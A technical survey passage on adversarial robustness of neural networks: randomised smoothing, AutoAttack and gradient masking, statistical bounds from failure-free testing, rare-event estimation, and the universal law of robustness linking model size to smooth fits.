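Nobody knows $p$ exactly for a large network, so one estimates it from $n$ noisy samples and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if all $n$ samples return class $A$, $p$ might be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the limit in that case solves $p^n=0.001$, so it is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a thousand unanimous samples certify a radius of at most 1.23, a hundred thousand at most 1.91, and a million at most 2.17, so each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius. More noise would raise these maximums, but $h$ would then have to recognise noisier images, so $p$ would fall.

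Cohen and colleagues used the method to certify 49% of ImageNet images as both correct and stable within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time. A radius of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by half its range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can move by only a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants whose certified regions extend further in some directions than in others, along with a series of results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve.

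The certificate applies to $g$ and gives no guarantee for $h$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $h$ could misclassify $x$ and every point in a tiny ball around it, but noisy samples would almost never land in that ball. The measured $p$ would then stay near 1, and the certified radius would be large. A user who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy $g$, which takes many runs of the network for each prediction and has a small chance of giving a wrong result because the samples were unrepresentative.

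A certificate for $g$ also does not mean that $g$ is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius of the ball around the adversarial example in which $g$ provably returns the wrong class.

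## How can the robustness of a whole model be estimated by sampling?

A certificate covers one input, but a deployed model may receive millions. To estimate the robustness of the whole model, a tester samples inputs, checks how robust the model is around each one, and uses the results to estimate its robustness on inputs outside the sample. This estimate can be wrong if the check misses a weakness around a sampled input or if the sample leaves out inputs where the model is weak.

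### What a failed attack is worth

Exact verification is too slow for most networks, so the check is usually an attack. The most common one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the input, or at a random point nearby, and for an $L_\infty$ ball it repeats

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(k)},y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $P$ brings the result back into the perturbation set if it has left.

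When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on it, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such example exists. One test in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) allowed a perturbation of 255/255, letting every pixel take any value. The attacker could substitute any other image, so robust accuracy should have been 0%, but one network still had 16% under an iterative attack.

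The usual cause is gradient masking, where the gradient gives no useful hint about where the nearest adversarial examples are. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly 0. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. It had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. The basic form of that loss is

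$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out.

Croce and Hein built this loss into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD, one with each loss. They start with steps of $2\epsilon$ and halve the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the highest loss so far has stopped rising. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, so masked gradients cannot affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

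The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any single one. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other version. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases. It also reversed some rankings. One defence was reported to have a robust accuracy of 68.7%, over 20 points better than a standard adversarially trained model, but under AutoAttack it scored 36.45% and the standard model scored 44.04%. For one classifier of handwritten digits, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 93.96% and a verifier had already proved that it was at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between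 the two. Few models have upper and lower bounds this close together.

AutoAttack became the standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for adversarial robustness. It remains noticeably stronger than plain PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), classifiers trained with one fast method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

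### When AutoAttack is not enough

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence can still defeat it without being robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and then combines predictions from several of its layers with a sorting rule. The randomness and the sorting rule both mask gradients. The researchers attacked it in stages on CIFAR-10:

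| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of sorting, tested on the original | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over many random runs | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, so the last one could easily be off by six points, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The attackers only had to study how the defence worked and remove whatever blocked their attacks. This required no new technique, but a fixed set of attacks cannot do it.

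Testers could have exposed the weak evaluation beforehand by retraining the last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the attack. The original evaluation code passed this check only 60% of the time.

Attacks can also make a model look less robust than it is. An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy only if its examples belong to the perturbation set. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the output of the previous stage, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the allowed size. They now save the adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

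*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack changes images so much that a detector could easily spot them. This matters for a system that screens its inputs, but it does not make the measured robust accuracy wrong.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose the check is reliable and finds no failures in $n$ independent trials. If the true failure rate were $q$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a rate of $q$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

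$$(1-q)^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

The 3 is $\ln 20\approx2.996$, and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ for small $q$. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the three million rises to about 4.7 million. The sample sizes for randomised smoothing came from the same calculation, and there a unanimous vote still left some doubt about $p$.

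The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it applies equally to a network with a thousand weights and one with a trillion. However, a standard test set is too small to support a strong claim. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

The trials must also be independent, and perturbations of the same image may not be. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 random perturbations of each of 1,000 images and counts them as three million independent trials. If one image in a thousand fails under every perturbation, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such image and the tester sees no failures. The tester would then claim an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, when the true rate is one in a thousand.

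The check used in each trial determines what counts as a failure. If each trial is an attack on a newly sampled input, three million unsuccessful attacks put an upper bound on the share of inputs on which that attack succeeds. The share of inputs that have an adversarial example could be much higher.

### Reaching failures too rare to sample

A model that answers 100 million queries a day and fails on one in a million fails about 100 times a day. A tester who saw no failures in 10,000 queries could not rule out 30,000 failures a day.

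Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by drawing from a different distribution, $\tilde r$, under which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{1}[\text{failure at }z_i]\,\frac{r(z_i)}{\tilde r(z_i)},\qquad z_i\sim\tilde r$$

If a linear classifier's boundary lies five standard deviations of noise away from the input, random noise crosses it with probability $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If the tester centres the noise on the boundary, half the samples fail, and 1,000 samples give an estimate of the original probability with a standard error of about 7.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 600 million trials for the same precision.

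The saving depends on knowing where the boundary is. A tester who moved the noise in the opposite direction would almost certainly see no failures and estimate a rate of 0. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling on text has to find actual inputs that cause the output, so the estimate will probably be 0 when that search is hard.

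An alternative is to model the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token (a word or part of a word). One version splits each activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations. Some of these may produce the rare token even if none of the original samples did.

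*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, where zero-failure testing could take up to three billion trials. It warns that the method makes the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so treating them as independent can cause a large error. For example, two quantities that always have the same size but independent random signs have a correlation of 0. If each exceeds some threshold once in a thousand samples, treating them as independent gives a probability of one in a million that both exceed it, when the true probability is one in two thousand.

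*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the worst queries in a test to the worst query in a larger set. Each query has a probability $p$ that the model's response shows an unwanted behaviour, and the method assumes that $-\log p$ for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has $p=e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and the worst of 10,000 has $p=e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, then each hundredfold increase halves $-\log p$, and the forecast for the worst of a million queries is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

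This method needs far fewer queries than the zero-failure bound because it also uses information from near misses, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail. The fit uses only the ten highest values, so a different test sample could change the forecast considerably. The forecast would also miss any kind of failure that none of the tested queries came close to causing.

### Robustness distributions

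Counting failures at one fixed $\epsilon$ does not show how close each input came to failing. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, record a critical $\epsilon$ for each input, the largest perturbation size at which a verifier can prove that the network still classifies it correctly. These values form the network's robustness distribution. Among inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation, the share with a critical $\epsilon$ at or above a given value is the robust accuracy at that value, so one distribution gives the robust accuracy at every $\epsilon$.

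Bosman and colleagues looked for critical values in 12 small classifiers of handwritten digits, using 100 training images and 100 test images. To find each value, they searched a grid of 200 perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399. If the verifier proves one size safe, all smaller sizes are safe, and if it finds an adversarial example, all larger sizes are unsafe, so the search can discard a large part of the grid after each result.

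Two of these networks show what a single accuracy figure can hide. On the training images, robust accuracy was:

| Network | $\epsilon=0.012$ | $\epsilon=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

A tester who used only a radius of 0.012, a common choice, would pick the first network because it has no very fragile images at that radius. However, about half of its images fail by 0.04. Class stability would not reveal the crossing either, because it is an average.

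The distributions also show that fragility depends partly on the image and partly on the network. If it depended only on the image, every network would have small critical values for the same images. The rank correlation of critical values between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

In a statistical test, the values for 11 of the 12 networks did not depart significantly from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that testers could therefore judge a network from a small sample. That seems plausible for the middle of the distribution but is much riskier for the tail, because 100 images contain almost no information about failures that occur once in 10,000, and distributions with many different tails would pass the test.

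The method is also limited by what the verifier can prove. For the 12 classifiers of digits, time or memory ran out near the critical value in only 2.6% of cases. On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not resolve any query for 19% to 62% of the images, depending on the network. For one adversarially trained classifier of traffic signs, the largest perturbation size proved safe and the smallest known to be unsafe differed by 0.048 on average, or about 12/255, which is more than the radius of 8/255 that many studies use.

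### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, turn a sample of such distances into a guarantee about the whole distribution. They don't require every input to be robust, because only a classifier that always gives the same answer could satisfy that. Instead they consider inputs on which the model is confident. Let $\mathrm{rob}(X)$ be the distance from a random input $X$ to the nearest point with a different prediction, and $\mathrm{conf}(X)$ the probability that the model assigns to its chosen class. The model is approximately globally robust at radius $R$ and confidence $c$ if

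$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{rob}(X)<R\;\big|\;\mathrm{conf}(X)\ge c\big)<\alpha$$

"Probably" refers to the chance $\delta$ that an unlucky sample makes the procedure certify something false.

The procedure draws $n$ inputs and records the distance and confidence of each. For a given confidence $c$, the claimed radius is the smallest distance among sampled inputs with confidence at least $c$, so no sampled input contradicts the claim.

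The zero-failure bound does not apply here, because the tester chooses $R$ after seeing the data and does so for many values of $c$. The sample has to be large enough that, for every pair $(R,c)$ at once, it includes a counterexample whenever counterexamples have a probability of at least $\tau$. Mathematicians call such a sample an $\epsilon$-net, where $\epsilon$ stands for the probability written here as $\tau$. Leaving out a negligible term, a sufficient size is

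$$n\ge\frac{2}{\tau\ln2}\Big(\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+2\ln(2n)\Big)$$

With $\tau=10^{-4}$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 989,534 samples. Checking one pair chosen in advance would take about 53,000 at the same confidence level. The first number is about 19 times as large because it allows the pair to be chosen after looking at the samples.

The bound on $\alpha$ is $\tau$ divided by the share of inputs for which the model's confidence is at least $c$. Blohm and colleagues required this share to be at least 1%, so their million samples support the claim that fewer than 1% of predictions with at least that confidence have a radius below the stated one. Reducing $\tau$ to one in a million would take about 127 million samples.

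The formula contains no term for the number of pixels, classes or weights, because the argument uses only the two numbers recorded for each input. Network size affects only how long each check takes. With PGD as the check, the procedure took about 12 seconds for a network with 39,000 parameters and 39 minutes for one with 9.5 million. An adversarially trained version of the larger network took about five hours. Using a verifier that computes linear bounds required relaxing $\tau$ to 0.0025, which reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs.

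Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks and compared each result with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs and inconsistent with it in 19, or 8%, although the chosen $\delta$ was 1%. They trace many of the 19 to particular splits of the data, and without those splits they count 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%. Removing splits after seeing the results favors the method. However, the comparison is noisy, because it is made at the worst confidence level, where few test images may remain. In the run that they plotted, only seven of the 10,000 images fell below the claimed radius.

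The guarantee has several limits. Since $\mathrm{rob}(X)$ measures only stability, a model that is confidently and stably wrong still passes. Very confident predictions get no certificate if the sample contains too few of them. When PGD is the check, the claimed radius is only the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example, and a closer one may exist. A verifier avoids this problem, but its loose bounds can make the radius too small to be useful.

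The researchers made the samples by adding Gaussian noise to held-out images rather than drawing new ones from the data distribution. For CIFAR-10, they made about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 images. The 211 consistent runs are therefore evidence that the method tolerates imperfect sampling, but the theorem did not guarantee that they would be consistent.

They also prove what happens when the sampled distribution differs from the one the model meets in use. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and $p_{\min}$ the required share of confident inputs. The bound on $\alpha$ becomes

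$$\frac{\tau+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

With $\tau=10^{-4}$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, the bound is 1% when the distributions match. It rises to 12% at $\Lambda=0.001$, and at $\Lambda=0.005$ it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The actual failure rate may rise much less than the bound, but the sample is no longer enough to establish that.

The zero-failure bound also weakens when the distribution shifts after testing. If the shift has size $\Lambda$, a failure rate below $q$ in testing guarantees only a rate below $q+\Lambda$ in use, so a shift of 0.001 raises the bound from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Testing on more samples from the old distribution reduces $q$ but not $\Lambda$. If a hospital tests a model on three million of its own scans, the result applies to future scans only if they resemble the old ones. A claim about other hospitals would require a sample of hospitals.

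## Must a model be very large to fit its data smoothly?

In general, $n$ unknowns are enough to solve $n$ equations, so a model with about $n$ adjustable parameters should be able to fit $n$ training examples. Many neural networks have far more parameters than that. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offered a partial explanation in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that for inputs with $d$ coordinates, a smooth fit, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant, needs about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as are needed just to fit the data.

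### The universal law of robustness

The law concerns data with noisy labels. Each label $y_i$ is a number between $-1$ and 1, and the same input can come with different labels. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs. No model can expect a mean squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, but a model can get below it on the training data by memorising the noise. Suppose that a function $f$, from a class with $p$ parameters, gets below it by a margin $\gamma$. Then, with high probability over the draw of the data,

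$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\gamma\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, and $\gtrsim$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The bound holds simultaneously for every function in the class, regardless of how $f$ was trained.

For example, if the true labels are $\pm1$ and one training label in ten has the wrong sign, the best prediction is $\pm0.8$ and $\sigma^2=0.36$. A network that reproduces every training label has $\gamma=0.36$ and $\gamma/\sigma=0.6$.

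The inputs also need a scale. On a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions, two random points lie about 1.4 apart, so a function that equals 1 at one of them and $-1$ at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. A constant near 1 is therefore about as smooth as a fit can be. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, $nd$ is a million, and the square root in the law comes to:

| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
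|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a score of 1 guarantees the prediction only within a distance of 0.1.

The table omits constants that greatly change its figures. For a finite set of $N$ models, Bubeck and Sellke give the explicit bound $\frac{\gamma}{100}\sqrt{nd/(c\ln N)}$, where $\ln N$ takes the place of $p$ and $c$ is a constant of the data. This reduces the 10 in the first row to less than 0.1. The constants in the proof are probably far from the best possible, but as it stands the law describes how the minimum slope scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$ and gives no usable figure for a particular network.

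### Isoperimetry and the proof

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of the distribution of inputs. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability, so a smooth function has little room to vary. Formally, a distribution satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,

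$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

With $c=L=1$, the chance that $f$ lies 0.5 or more from its mean is at most 57% in 10 dimensions and 0.00075% in 100. Gaussian distributions with a total variance of about 1 have this property with a moderate $c$, and so do uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled cubes.

In the simplest case, fair coin flips decide the labels, $-1$ or 1, and $f$ must match them exactly. The mean of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of the two values. Say that value is 1. By isoperimetry, $f$ equals 1 at a random input with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2cL^2))$. About half of the $n$ labels are 1, and the inputs are independent, so the probability that $f$ matches all of those labels is at most this bound to the power $n/2$. Up to constants, that is $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.

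A class of models has many chances to succeed. If it contains $N$ functions, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the probability that any of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound):

$$N\exp\!\left(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(\ln N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right)$$

A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The last step is to express $\ln N$ in terms of the number of parameters, $p$. Weights vary continuously, but rounding them finely enough barely changes the outputs, so a finite grid of weight values can approximate the whole class. If each weight takes one of $m$ values, then $N=m^p$ and $\ln N=p\ln m$. For 32-bit numbers, $\ln m$ is about 22. Treating $\ln m$ as a constant and solving for $L$ gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

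With 10,000 examples, 100 dimensions and $L=2$, the exponent for a single function is $-250{,}000$. Allowing a class of functions with 10,000 weights of 32 bits adds at most about 220,000 to the exponent, so a fit remains practically impossible. With a million weights, the added term would be about 22 million, and the argument would no longer rule out a fit.

The full proof also covers approximate fits. For the training error of $f$ to fall below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels. A smooth function is nearly constant over the data, so its outputs hardly correlate with the noise. But a function that is nearly constant over all the data could not separate two classes, so the theorem allows a mixture of several distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry. A smooth function can then take a different value on each cluster.

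For data spread evenly over a sphere, $nd$ parameters are also roughly enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at every training input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n g(\|x-x_i\|)\,y_i$$

where $g$ falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. The training inputs are more than 1 apart with high probability, so $f$ fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant stays moderate however large $n$ and $d$ are. It takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to store, $d$ coordinates and a label for each example. This function has learned nothing, though. Almost any new input is also more than 1 away from every training input, where $f$ returns 0. A model can thus meet the law's requirement on size, fit its data smoothly and still be useless.

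### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018) on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. With adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Going by the number of examples alone, one would expect to need tens of thousands of parameters, and going by $nd$ with all 784 pixels, 47 million.

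Neither is close. But the pixels of a digit don't vary independently, so the relevant $d$ may be an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the images vary. Bubeck and Sellke assume it is between 15 and 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters.

They call the comparison highly speculative for several reasons. The law relates training error to a Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images. The law uses Euclidean distance, but the experiments used $L_\infty$. Nobody knows the noise level of MNIST. The theorem also can't be applied directly, because for ten clusters, $\gamma=0.1$ and 95% confidence, its conditions require about 74 million examples. Finally, the assumed effective dimension spans a factor of ten, so a wide range of experimental results would have seemed to match.

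Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. If the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of values per image, a robust model needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist only because nobody had trained one large enough. However, they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size that researchers were already using.

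They give a reason why 40 could be too low. Data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. A sphere of radius $r$ counts as $d/r^2$ dimensions instead of $d$, so at $r=0.2$, 40 dimensions would count as 1,000 and the model would need 14 billion parameters. Until someone can measure the effective dimension in the sense isoperimetry requires, the ImageNet figure is a guess, uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

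### Which assumptions carry the result?

The law would fail without label noise. If every label equals the first coordinate of its input, a linear function with $d$ parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits any number of examples. Real labels do contain errors, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate of about 3.3% for the most-cited datasets. For two classes, that makes $\sigma^2$ about 0.13. For a perfect fit, the factor $(\gamma/\sigma)^2$ reduces the required number of parameters to about an eighth of $nd$, before other constants.

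The law also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large. Without this limit, a single weight could encode an entire list of functions in its digits, and the parameter count would be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which one adjustable parameter, as large as $2^{2^d}$, selects a function that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels. That parameter needs about a thousand binary digits in 10 dimensions and about $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions. No real network works this way, so the assumption excludes little in practice, but the example shows that the law is about how much information the weights hold.

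For the same reason, compressing a large network doesn't get around the law. The bound still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, a method known as distillation. Pruning a network until only $s$ weights are nonzero replaces $p$ with $s$ in the bound, apart from a logarithm of the original size. Convolutional networks use the same weight at many positions in an image, and each shared weight counts once.

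For a network with $D$ layers, the lower bound on the slope is $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, so with a fixed number of parameters it falls as the network gets deeper and narrower. But Bubeck and Sellke show that the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, and they know of no example in which depth helps. The law therefore gives no good reason to prefer deep networks to wide ones.

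Isoperimetry matters most. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped it and allowed any distribution of inputs within distance 1 of the origin. Their bound is

$$L(f)\gtrsim\gamma\sqrt{\frac np}$$

Without the factor $d$, moderate over-parameterisation, with $p$ proportional to $n$, might be enough. The supporting example is that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, where $nd$ is about 150 million. But if $d$ is replaced by an effective dimension of 20, $nd$ is only a million, so this example doesn't distinguish between the two laws.

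Their bound is even weaker than it looks. Von Berg and colleagues explain why some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable. Outputs between $-1$ and 1 cannot be far from their mean, however steep the function is, and this alone shows that a class of functions with far too few parameters cannot fit the noise. A concentration bound that does not involve $d$ adds information only about functions with a very small Lipschitz constant. The right-hand side of the distribution-free law therefore exceeds 1 only for classes too small to contain any function that fits the data. The claim that a smooth fit takes $nd$ parameters, when $n$ are enough for a fit, depends entirely on how the data are spread.

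If the inputs satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, a weaker form of concentration, Bubeck and Sellke get a minimum slope of about $n\sqrt d/p$, so a smooth fit needs about $n\sqrt d$ parameters. In the running example that is 100,000 parameters, between the 10,000 needed for a bare fit and the million needed under the full law.

Wu, Huang and Zhang proved another bound, which holds for models of any size:

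$$L(f)\gtrsim\gamma\,n^{1/d}$$

As the number of examples grows, they get closer together, and a model that fits two close neighbours with different noisy labels must have a steep slope between them. The slope grows roughly as $n^{1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. In 100 dimensions this has little effect, since $10{,}000^{1/100}$ is about 1.1. For MNIST, with an effective dimension of 10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 3. The constants again shrink the bound, here by a factor of more than 700.

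Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude that large datasets can hurt robustness, and they suggest using less data or adding input dimensions to spread the examples out. That advice seems poor for most purposes. Fewer examples make a smooth fit easier because there is less noise to memorise, but they also leave less to learn from. They also prove that, for some distributions, any method that returns smooth functions needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ to predict well.

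### Other losses and robust generalisation

The universal law uses squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2025) extends the law to a broad family of losses that includes squared error and common classification losses, so the dependence on size is not specific to squared error.

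A larger gap lies between a smooth fit to the training data and robustness on new data, which is what users care about. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards it. Within a perturbation set of radius $\epsilon$, the output changes by at most $L\epsilon$, so a function that fits the clean data with error $\sigma^2-\gamma$ has a worst-case training error of at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma}+L\epsilon)^2$. On new data its worst-case error is at least $\sigma^2$. The difference between the two, the robust generalisation gap, is therefore at least

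$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma}+L\epsilon\big)^2$$

With $\sigma^2=0.36$, $\gamma=0.2$, $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least $0.36-0.25=0.11$. So a smooth model that has memorised noise looks more robust on its training data than it will be in use.

Only a rich enough class of functions can have such a gap, and More and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class, the bound has the same order as before, $n^{1/d}$. For functions with a small worst-case loss, their bound also depends on $\epsilon$, and for a fixed $\epsilon$ it stops growing with $n$. This change in order comes from the method of proof and does not mean that smoother fits exist, because these functions still fit the clean data below the noise level and the $n^{1/d}$ bound still applies to them. Neither bound contains $p$, and the work includes no experiments, so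 it leaves open how a network's size affects its robustness on new data.

### A law for classifiers

Another weakness of the global Lipschitz constant in this setting is that it depends only on the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat nearly everywhere and steep only in tiny regions that a random input will rarely hit. The law applies equally to this function and to one that is steep throughout.

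Von Berg and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with class stability $S(h)$, the average distance to the decision boundary. Their law applies to a finite class of classifiers, with $p$ now defined as the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class has on new data. If $h$ gets below this on the training data by $\gamma$, then with high probability

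$$S(h)<\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\gamma}}\right\}$$

where $K$ is a fixed constant. The first term normally dominates when $d$ is large and $p\ge n$. Without its constants it is 0.1 for 10,000 parameters in the running example and 1 for a million, the reciprocals of the earlier minimum slopes. A classifier that fits noise with about $n$ parameters must have its decision boundary close to the typical input.

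The result also holds for networks whose units switch abruptly between two values, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. It assumes a finite class of networks, but every network stored in a computer belongs to one, with $p$ at most about 22 times the number of 32-bit weights. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues need a further condition, because a tiny change in the weights can flip every prediction. For example, the score $w\tanh(x)$ reverses its sign everywhere when $w$ passes through 0. They therefore also measure the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which they call normalised co-stability. This quantity is never larger than class stability and follows a similar law.

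Isoperimetry limits class stability, however large the model. Suppose the data form a single Gaussian cloud with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate. The most stable way to split it into two equal classes is a flat boundary through the centre, and the average distance to that boundary is $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.08 in 100 dimensions. Even a model with a million parameters cannot raise this distance to 1. High stability is possible when the data form separate clusters and each cluster belongs mostly to one class. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to such mixtures, which is the version that matters for real classification problems.

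They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had widths of 128 to 1,024. On CIFAR-10, class stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off, with test accuracy staying around 50% for the fully connected networks. MNIST networks with abruptly switching units showed a similar trend.

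There were two exceptions. In eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks had trained for up to seven epochs (passes through the data) to reach 99%, while the widest had trained for only two, and longer training keeps moving the boundary away from the data. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across all widths. On artificial Gaussian data with small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, but with large variance it fell again in the widest networks. This fits the theory, which relies on concentrated data, but von Berg and colleagues say that confirming it would take more widths and more complex datasets.

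The stability figures come from attacks, which can overestimate the distance to the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues call their values conservative lower bounds because they recorded a distance of 2 when no attack succeeded within that distance. The values are lower bounds only for those images, and attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images. Most of the failures were in the largest networks. If attacks also overestimate the distance more in wide networks, measured stability could rise with width even where the true distance doesn't. A verifier could check this on a few small networks.

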